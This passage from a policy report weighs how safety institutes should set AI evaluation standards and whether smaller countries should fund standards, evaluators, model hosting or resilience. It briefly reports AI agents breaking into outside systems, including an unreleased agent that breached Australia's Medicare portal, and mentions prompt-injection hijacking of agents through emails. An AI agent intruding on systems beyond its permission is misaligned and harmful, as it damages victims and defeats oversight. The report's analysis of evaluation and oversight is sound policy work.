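UK AISI led the cyber part of the exercise. It ran the same hacking tasks as the EU AI Office and Australia on two open-weight models, Model E and Model F. The three teams agreed to start with ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each then changed one setting at a time.

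The choice of benchmark made more difference than any setting. Both models did far worse on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level tasks, than on the 79 easier tasks of InterCode. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered Model E's performance but not Model F's. One likely reason is that Model F had two other settings that limited its randomness. Two laboratories could therefore report the same temperature and still run the model under different conditions.

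Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, so a laboratory that ran each task only once could have got quite a different score. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts but barely fell over the next five.

A standard should not permanently fix settings such as token limits. Model E ran out of tokens in 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit barely improved its score, and both models gained little beyond one million tokens. Based on this evidence, a committee might reasonably have set a limit of 2.5 million. GPT-6.2 Astra later used nearly 30 times that many tokens in its median run on Zero Energy, so the limit would have made a very dangerous model look harmless.

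A better rule would require evaluators to disclose their settings and show that a larger budget does not raise the score. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* proposes similar disclosures, including the system tested, its tools, the methods used to bring out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. With this information, readers could see why two assessments of the same model, such as those of GLM-5.2, gave different scores.

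### UK AISI's paper of October 2026

At the UN on 22 September 2026, the British prime minister committed the UK to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely. AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) on 12 October. The institute writes that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to contribute to an industry-wide effort and to establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards".

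AISI describes the paper as a view of which practices are most urgent and how it will work with others to develop them. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, calls it technical guidance, which makes it sound more finished than it is.

The paper mainly argues that risks now appear earlier, during development, and that developers' practices have not kept up. Voluntary advice is useful because the law is weak during development. The EU's AI Act largely excludes testing before a model reaches the market, and the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an unreleased model. The institute also has a practical reason to avoid threatening developers, since it depends on them for access to their next models. The paper presents CAISSI, the American centre, as a partner, which makes it harder for the US government to treat the work as foreign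 regulation.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that the American agencies have published for incidents during training and evaluation. They cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting an incident. For example, a developer should notify government and confirm that an agent is contained before letting it resume work. A host country would want such advice to tell developers to notify the victim's government as well as their own, as OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach shows.

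Best-practice advice has a mixed record of influencing developers. Before the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, the British government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. This later became common, and the EU's code now expects signatories to have a safety framework. But some developers broke the promises about access that they made at the summit. Advice seems to work best when it asks for something that developers can do with little effort and others can easily check.

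### The institutes' role in international standards, and China's

CSIS wants the network to agree on definitions and test procedures so that governments measure models the same way even if, for example, one requires more robustness than another. It also wants the United States to use the network to shape rules that would mainly affect American companies. Other members may have similar motives, which a host country should keep in mind.

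Thurnherr proposes that the British and American institutes share evaluation standards, risk-management standards and definitions of an incident by default. They would be more careful with detailed test methods, which could show an attacker how to get dangerous help from a model, and would normally keep unreleased models and their results out of the network. A standard could sensibly be divided in a similar way. An institute can publish its method and keep the questions secret, so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST began a programme in July 2026 that tests models on withheld data.

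OpenAI proposes that national institutes set shared methods and recognise each other's evidence. It also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check. These criteria could save small institutes a lot of work. But OpenAI will be among the companies assessed against them, so institutes should help draft the criteria before relying on them.

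China is not a member of the network, but its national standards body votes in the ISO and IEC committee on AI. Chinese experts can therefore help write the formal standards but not the network's joint tests, whose methods those standards may later adopt. The argument for including China is that its open-weight models are used worldwide and its developers publish few safety results, but critics could object that sharing methods for bringing out dangerous abilities could help a rival or a criminal.

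Countries can make progress without settling the question of membership. Laboratories in Beijing can already download Inspect. If the network publishes its definitions and reporting formats, Chinese developers and evaluators can adopt them without joining, and national standards bodies can then propose them to the ISO and IEC committee, where China has a vote. The institutes can keep sensitive test methods private. Under this approach, China has little influence over the first draft, which may make Chinese companies less willing to follow it.

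### How standards fail

ISO says that a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. If the length of cyber task that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated in February 2026, it would grow over those 36 months by a factor of:

2<sup>36/4.7</sup> ≈ 200

A committee that started work on a formal standard today could not safely assume anything about the models it would cover. Defenders of formal standards answer that the slow procedure gives every country a chance to object, which makes the result more widely acceptable. They add that vocabulary, reporting formats and management duties change much more slowly than models do. This is a good reason to put those in a formal standard and leave test settings to a document that institutes can revise every few months.

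*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that most AI risk-management standards were written for narrow systems, and that experts have no stable consensus on frontier models. It adds that developers' new safety practices often conflict with established frameworks. Even if standards committees worked faster, they would still have to choose between those practices and frameworks without good evidence.

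Large developers can also dominate the drafting because they can afford to send people to every meeting. OpenAI lists at least nine standards bodies and industry groups that it takes part in, while a small institute may struggle to send one person to even one. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" and that such requests could look like "moat digging", meaning that the leading companies might write rules that keep smaller rivals out, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

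Developers know technical details that nobody else does, such as how to monitor thousands of agents at once, and a standards committee without them would ask for measures that do not work. This is the usual argument for involving them, but their expertise is a poor reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable. In ISO each country has one vote, which limits the companies' formal power, but the people who write the drafts still have the most influence. A government can partly correct this by paying its own evaluators and independent academics to attend. An institute can also write the first draft and ask developers to comment on it.

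Many standards name a test without saying what counts as a pass. Schwab and colleagues found this in most of the evaluation rules they mapped. A developer can then run the test, get an alarming result and still claim to have complied. Evaluators defend the omission on scientific grounds. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes UK AISI's view that the science is "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise calls the measurement of AI safety relatively immature. UK AISI's view is more credible because, unlike the developers behind the forum, it does not benefit from the lack of a pass mark.

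The defence is weaker for narrow claims than for the claim that a model is safe. A buyer could demand that known attacks hijack an agent in no more than 1% of attempts. The standard would have to specify the number of attempts, because ten failed attacks in a row would prove little, and supporting a 1% limit takes about 368. Thurnherr thinks each country may reasonably want to set its own risk thresholds. An international standard can leave the thresholds to each country and still specify the test and the number of runs.

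Companies can also comply only on paper. Anthropic had signed the EU's code and held ISO/IEC 42001 certification since January 2025, but its agents still broke into other organisations' systems. The certificate covers procedures, which the company may well have followed, but a customer could easily have thought it covered the models themselves.

Defenders reply that paperwork creates a record that others can check later. If a developer tells the AI Office that it monitors its agents in real time and an incident shows that it does not, the Office can fine it for giving false information. Without the written commitment, nobody could show that the company had broken it. This works only if somebody checks, so an institute that writes a standard should include at least one requirement that an outsider can test without the developer's help, such as how the public version of the model responds to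 a published set of attacks.

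## Whether to put open standards or domestic capability first

Open standards cost little to write, but the people who write good ones have usually spent a long time testing models. A government with limited money therefore has to decide whether to fund standards or domestic capability first. The debate is confusing because people use "capability" for anything from a dozen testers to a national AI developer that competes with OpenAI.

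### What each kind of capability costs

A country can hire evaluators and buy them secure computers, host and adapt open-weight models, or build a frontier model.

Evaluators are the cheapest form of domestic capability. DSIT's research plans allocated UK AISI £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, and the government announced a further £120 million in October 2026. The institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26. Australia announced A$29.9 million for its institute in November 2025. The Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR* lists the funding as A$29.8 million over four years, followed by A$7.9 million a year.

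| Institute | Published budget | Average per year in Australian dollars |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £240 million over four years, before the October addition | About 115 million |
| CAISI | US$10 million a year | About 14 million |
| Singapore | A$11 million a year | 11 million |
| Canada | A$50 million over five years | 10 million |
| Australia | A$29.8 million over four years | About 7.5 million |

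The Singaporean and Canadian figures and the British conversion come from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. The American conversion uses an assumed rate of 70 US cents to the Australian dollar.

Many specialists think Australia is spending too little. In a survey of 139 AI safety professionals by the think tank Good Ancestors, 77% recommended a minimum operating budget of A$25 million, according to Failure First. Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* argues for up to A$100 million a year. But CAISI, with about twice the budget of Australia's institute, has published the longest series of government tests of Chinese models. It belongs to a much larger agency, which probably helps, but its record suggests a small institute can do useful work if it tests only a few things.

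The money also takes time to produce results, and a new institute should expect to test little in its first year. Planning papers that Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom-of-information law list recruitment, computer purchases and security work alongside setting up the testing. Tim Ayres, the responsible minister, said Australia's institute was still recruiting as it began work, according to the news agency AAP.

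The cost of hosting open-weight models varies widely. At the low end, a government can pay a company by the token, or buy the three servers that a very large model such as Kimi K3 needs. Adapting a model to a national language costs more because it requires collecting text and training the model on it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) reports that Ukraine is adapting Google's open-weight Gemma in this way. Programmes meant to serve a whole economy are far larger. India's AI strategy, which also supports homegrown models, is worth $1.25 billion, according to Chatham House. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven very large data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money. The British spending settlement that gave UK AISI £240 million also set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit,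 according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

A country that runs its own copy of a model can keep using it if a foreign government restricts exports. Its evaluators can also test the model exactly as ministries and hospitals use it. However, they learn nothing directly about closed models. The chips also usually come from an American company. Japan's Noetra project plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and Brookings notes that this leaves it exposed to American jurisdiction. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* says that many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a country that adopts them uncritically replaces one dependence with another.

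Almost no single country can afford to build a frontier model. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that a group of allied democracies would need roughly $500 billion over four years. He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders.

| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and the data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Energy subsidies and other payments to limit domestic opposition | $80 billion |
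| Staff, including compensation for the shares they give up in American companies | $65 billion |
| Rented and requisitioned computers until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Buying about half of the members' existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents to help write the code | $3 billion |

These items total $486 billion to $511 billion. Leicht admits that his chip and data-centre figures could be far off but thinks they are the right order of magnitude. In an interview with Reed (2026), he said he expected each six months of delay to add about $100 billion. Even the original estimate is more than 1,000 times what the UK has committed to UK AISI for four years.

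Leicht's total is a better guide for a treasury than other, far lower published figures, because it covers the whole project. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the computers for it $20.6 billion. These figures cover one run and one cluster, but a frontier developer needs many experiments and failed attempts for each model it releases. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge this, and they warn that the method behind the projections is unreliable.

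### The case for standards first

An evaluation examines one model, and the evaluators have to start again when the developer replaces it. A test method that large buyers or regulators adopt applies to every developer that wants to sell to those buyers or in those regulators' markets, including developers that do not exist yet. It also saves each country from developing the same test separately. A dozen specialists can write a test method, so countries that will never train a frontier model can contribute.

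The Tony Blair Institute recommends that existing regulators write open tests for their own sectors and align them with other countries' tests. If health regulators in five countries agreed on one test for medical assistants, a supplier could enter all five markets with a single set of results. The five governments could also buy together, and a foreign developer would find their combined business harder to refuse than any one country's.

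The institute's best example of how a small country can gain influence is scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library that began in French public research and has been downloaded more than 3.8 billion times. France is not a small country, but the library needed no frontier model and works on modest computers. The comparison with safety standards is limited because scikit-learn spread by saving its users work, whereas a safety test may cost a developer money and produce an embarrassing result.

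UK AISI's Inspect is a closer comparison, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect that it could significantly lower costs for new companies that test AI. But UK AISI wrote Inspect for its own evaluators, who found its faults by using it. A country that published software without having its own evaluators use it would probably produce tools that nobody needed.

Chatham House gives another reason to favour standards. It warns that too much emphasis on research can become a trap, partly because trained researchers leave for better-paid jobs abroad, and suggests that work on preferred national and commercial standards might do more for a country's AI industry. A published test stays in use even if its author moves abroad. However, Chatham House is discussing economic growth, and a standard that helps local companies sell their products may do little to reveal dangers in foreign ones.

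Since anyone can use an open standard for free, each government also has a reason to wait for another to pay for it. This is less of a problem for tests that only one country is likely to write well. Kenya gained a Kiswahili version of the network's fraud tests by taking part, and no other member had much reason to produce one. A country with little money should therefore write tests for its own languages, laws or industries rather than general tests of coding or hacking, which the larger institutes will write anyway.

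### The case for capability first

Brookings describes "regulation without independent capability" as "dependence management", and says Europe has relied far too heavily on regulation. Its criticism is mainly about computers, models and industry, but also applies to a government that requires test results it cannot check.

Domestic capability also improves the standards. In the international network's joint tests, evaluators noticed hidden differences in settings that a committee of lawyers and officials could not have found. Somebody has to check later whether a developer followed the standard, which takes much the same skill as writing it.

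Supporters of standards can reply that a small country can use its allies' testers instead of having its own. This works while the allies have time and share the country's concerns, but UK AISI, for example, has little reason to check whether a model gives bad advice about another country's benefits system. The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) adds that governments have used dependence as leverage in other areas of security. It argues that an Australian institute would give the country a place in international discussions and reduce its reliance on others for technical safety work.

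Events since then support part of this argument. Australia's evaluators now work with those of other countries, so it is included among the institutes. But OpenAI did not report the Medicare breach to Australia's AI Safety Institute, which suggests that employing evaluators had not yet made the institute the obvious contact for foreign developers.

The risk that a foreign government will withdraw access is a weaker argument for hiring evaluators than it seems, because evaluators cannot prevent a cut-off. UK AISI had more testers than its American counterpart and still went without Mythos 5.1. But evaluators can tell a hospital or ministry which substitute is good enough and what its weaknesses are. Chatham House similarly recommends that even countries that choose to align closely with one superpower keep enough technical staff to evaluate foreign systems, so they still have options if the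 terms get worse.

Domestic hosting protects a country if foreign suppliers cut it off, at least until its chips need replacing. It protects ordinary work much better than security. An open-weight model a few months behind the frontier can keep summarising patients' records, but it may be a poor defence against an attacker who uses the newest closed model.

### Specialising in something foreign developers need

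A country can also get AI developers or their governments to listen by supplying something they want. Chatham House advises middle powers, countries with some influence but no frontier developer, to find one or two areas where they can do this and concentrate their investment there. Its main examples are ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines used to print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. A middle power could then negotiate long-term access to advanced models in return for what it supplies.

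Most countries have no equivalent of ASML, but many have electricity, land or money, which the United Arab Emirates used to negotiate access to American models and a large data centre. An institute could use the same kind of bargain for oversight. The Australian government, for example, could have made its support for OpenAI's data centre project near Sydney conditional on early access for its evaluators and a named contact for incidents. Such a clause costs the developer little compared with the data centre, so the government would need much less bargaining power to get it than to change how the company trains its models.

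Experts disagree about how hard middle powers should push Washington. Leicht thinks a coalition building its own frontier model would have to threaten to withhold chip-making machines and materials if Washington blocked its purchases of American chips. Brookings warns that using these supplies as leverage would provoke the confrontation that middle powers should avoid. Brookings' advice is safer for a modest request such as access for evaluators. Threatening the world's chip supply over a testing agreement would be disproportionate, and few governments would believe the threat.

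A speciality can also move abroad. Google bought the British company DeepMind in 2014 for around $500 million. Chatham House now considers the loss a major strategic failure and recommends that governments gain the power to block such sales. A testing company could similarly lose its staff to a frontier developer, and investment laws don't prevent such hiring.

The Tony Blair Institute favours specialising in adapting models, collecting data, maintaining software and writing tests. It calls a national model built from scratch a poor use of public money, because the model would almost certainly fall behind within months and would still need foreign chips. In its view, a country should be able to train models but does not need to own one. This advice is useful for a safety institute because evaluators who have adapted an open-weight model themselves know how easily training can weaken its safeguards,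 and they can learn this without their country paying to build its own model.

### Whether a domestic frontier model would improve oversight

Abecassis and colleagues compare four ways for a country to get frontier AI: importing closed models, adopting open ones, supporting a national company, and joining a multinational project. They conclude that only the multinational project can keep up with the frontier and protect sovereignty at a bearable cost. Members would share computers and data and try to attract researchers home. They argue that members would also become "rule-makers" in AI governance because other governments would take them more seriously.

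The evidence that domestic capability is feasible is mixed. The blueprint reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, but this includes people who left decades ago and may not want to return. Its figures on computing power are more discouraging. In October 2025, by its count, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips and the rest of the G7 together had 79,000. Any serious attempt to catch up would need American chips, and an American government that restricted Fable 5 for security reasons might well refuse to help allies build their own version.

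Leicht agrees that only a frontier model would make a country safe from a cut-off, but he told Reed that probably no treasury in the world would happily buy its share of such a speculative project. He also rejects cheaper versions in *The Moonshot*, arguing that a model several months behind cannot make up for the best models if Washington keeps them to itself, and that importing is better if Washington sells them freely. guywj replies in *The Future's Not Set* that setting such a high standard risks becoming a case for doing nothing.

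The blueprint sounds more optimistic about partial success, since the money would still attract talent and produce useful data. But Abecassis and colleagues agree with Leicht that only frontier-competitive models would reduce members' vulnerability. A country that joins for security should therefore judge the project by whether it can reach the frontier, not by whether it trains staff and builds data centres.

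The benefit for oversight is smaller still. People who have trained a frontier model know which safety work is difficult and which excuses are weak, so an institute that hired them would ask foreign developers better questions. A well-run project might also attract researchers who care about safety, and according to the blueprint, this could push other developers to improve. But owning a model would not give a country the right to inspect foreign ones. Its citizens would still use American and Chinese models, and attackers abroad could use any model they chose.

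The country would also have another developer to oversee, one its own government had invested in. Ministers who had spent billions on a model would be reluctant to hear that it was dangerous. Their institute's criticism of foreign models would look like an attempt to help the domestic product, as CAISI's criticism of Chinese models already does to some readers. Leicht's plan would make this worse, because he expects governments may have to protect the new model from foreign competition. In *Import Imperatives*, he warns governments against forcing their own institutions to use weaker domestic products.

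Staffing would also be a problem. Each member government would need a team to help ministers and the project's staff understand each other, and Leicht suggests modelling these teams on the British taskforce that became UK AISI. A country with 20 good evaluators might lose half of them to this work. An institute that wants to practise studying a model's internals can already do most of that with an open-weight model, at almost no cost.

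### Whether standards written without access stay relevant

An institute that has no access to unreleased closed models can still base its standards on open-weight ones. How outdated those standards are depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. UK AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for cyber skills. The Centre for Future Generations cites an average of about three months across many tests, and the blueprint gives both a three-month figure and one of more than six. Drafting and agreeing on the standards adds to the delay.

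The gap could also grow. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers not to publish the weights of the most dangerous models. If that happens, an institute without access to closed models might set a danger threshold for hacking or biology that those models had passed a year earlier.

Other standards depend much less on early access. An institute can use an ordinary account to test how a product on sale handles Telugu, or whether hidden instructions in an email can hijack it. It doesn't need to see any model to write rules on how quickly a developer should notify a foreign victim. A country without early access should work on these standards and take its capability thresholds from institutes with access to the newest models.

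The Centre for Future Generations wants safety institutes to lead in setting the thresholds at which developers may publish a model's weights. This would fill a gap, because each developer now decides alone. But an institute that sees models only after release can hardly judge whether the next one passes, since that decision has to come before release, though it can help design the tests.

### The case for resilience and secure imports instead

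Leicht doubts that middle powers can do much about AI development abroad, and he would put neither priority first. He would instead spend money and effort on limiting the damage from misuse and on getting reliable access to foreign models. Criminals may target rich countries whose governments have been slow to prepare, and stronger defences work whichever model the criminals use. He sees Europe's rearmament as a chance to pay for such defences.

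His import strategy distinguishes three risks:

| Risk | What the supplier does | Leicht's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Raises prices or delivers a weaker model | Avoid dependence on one supplier, and build software that works with several models |
| Shortage | Gives scarce computing power to other customers | Buy from data centres in several countries, and build some at home |
| Cut-off | Stops all access | Run security-critical work in protected domestic data centres, and keep an allied developer such as Mistral as a fallback |

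He wants governments to negotiate these terms with developers for the whole country, because a company with an ordinary subscription has little power to enforce anything. Forethought, a research group, likewise considers secure access to frontier AI the most effective way to preserve middle powers' economic and military strength.

In June 2026 the American government stopped foreign access to two models, which no contract with Anthropic could have prevented. Leicht describes a complete cut-off as a "nuclear option" that would damage the exporting country's credibility for a long time, but he writes in *The Moonshot* that the government did not seriously consider the effect on allies. The fallback developer would have helped with routine work, but Leicht's argument against models that trail the frontier suggests it would not have replaced the lost cyber capabilities.

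Resilience also depends on evaluators more than the argument implies. Somebody has to test the models to warn network operators. A government that buys AI under a national contract also needs testers to tell whether the supplier has delivered a weaker version. Evaluators are therefore useful even if they never influence a developer.

The Centre for Future Generations proposes pursuing resilience and domestic alternatives together. It says European money goes mostly to computers and training, with comparatively little for preparing society for misuse. It would use part of the EU's €2 trillion in yearly public purchasing to support European open-weight developers, but let agencies buy closed models where these are materially better. That exception matters because, by the Centre's account, Mistral's models are six to 12 months behind the leaders and cost more per token. A country with a small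 budget lacks this purchasing power and would do better to fund resilience first.

### What A$30 million can buy

Suppose a country has A$30 million for four years, or A$7.5 million a year. UK AISI's 2025–26 budget came to roughly £660,000 per technical employee, and at that rate the country could afford about six technical employees. But the British budget also covers other staff, computing and research, so the plans below assume that a specialist costs A$350,000 a year, including salary and overheads. That figure is illustrative, and a real institute should use local prices.

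| Priority | Yearly spending | What the country gives up | Result after two years that would show the choice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | 10 specialists (A$3.5 million), translation and joint tests (A$2 million), grants for shared tools and committee work (A$1.5 million), computing (A$0.5 million) | Secure facilities for testing unreleased models | No foreign institute, developer or large buyer uses any of its tests |
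| Evaluators | 14 specialists (A$4.9 million), secure computers (A$1.6 million), computing and model use (A$1 million) | Most work on international standards | No developer has shared a model before release, and the institute's other findings only repeat those of larger institutes |
| Hosting | 8 specialists (A$2.8 million), servers and a secure site (A$4 million), local-language data (A$0.7 million) | Most tests of closed models | Few agencies use the hosted models, or evaluators could have done the same tests on rented servers |
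| Resilience and imports | 10 specialists (A$3.5 million), grants to hospitals and utilities (A$4 million) | Most influence on developers and on shared tests | Operators fix the flaws they hear about no faster than before |

The table does not include a frontier model because A$30 million (about US$21 million) would pay for roughly an hour and a half of Leicht's four-year project.

The evaluators' plan is the best starting point for most countries because it is the easiest to change. People who have spent a year testing models can later write standards, advise a purchasing department or warn a hospital. By contrast, servers lose value quickly, and a grant to a utility is gone once spent. The country should hire the 14 evaluators in stages, and could begin with eight who test open-weight models and the public versions of closed ones. Computing would be a minor expense. UK AISI estimates that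 a long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so 1,000 of them would cost about A$66,000.

By the end of the second year, the institute would know whether developers were willing to share unreleased models. If they were, it should spend the remaining money on security and more evaluators. If they refused, a secure laboratory would stand mostly empty, and the evaluators should switch to working on standards for local languages and warnings for network operators.

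Some countries have good reasons to start with something else. A country whose languages the large institutes neglect can start with standards, because its translators and reviewers offer expertise others lack. A country whose hospitals take months to fix known flaws should start with resilience, because better warnings would not help them. Hosting should come first only if agencies have work they cannot legally or safely send abroad.

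The government should write down what would count as failure before it spends the money, or the institute will be tempted to count reports and meetings as success. A formal international standard takes about three years, so reviewers should check after two years whether anyone uses the institute's draft tests. Hospitals may fix flaws faster because of unrelated funding, so reviewers should also compare hospitals that received warnings and grants with similar ones that did not.
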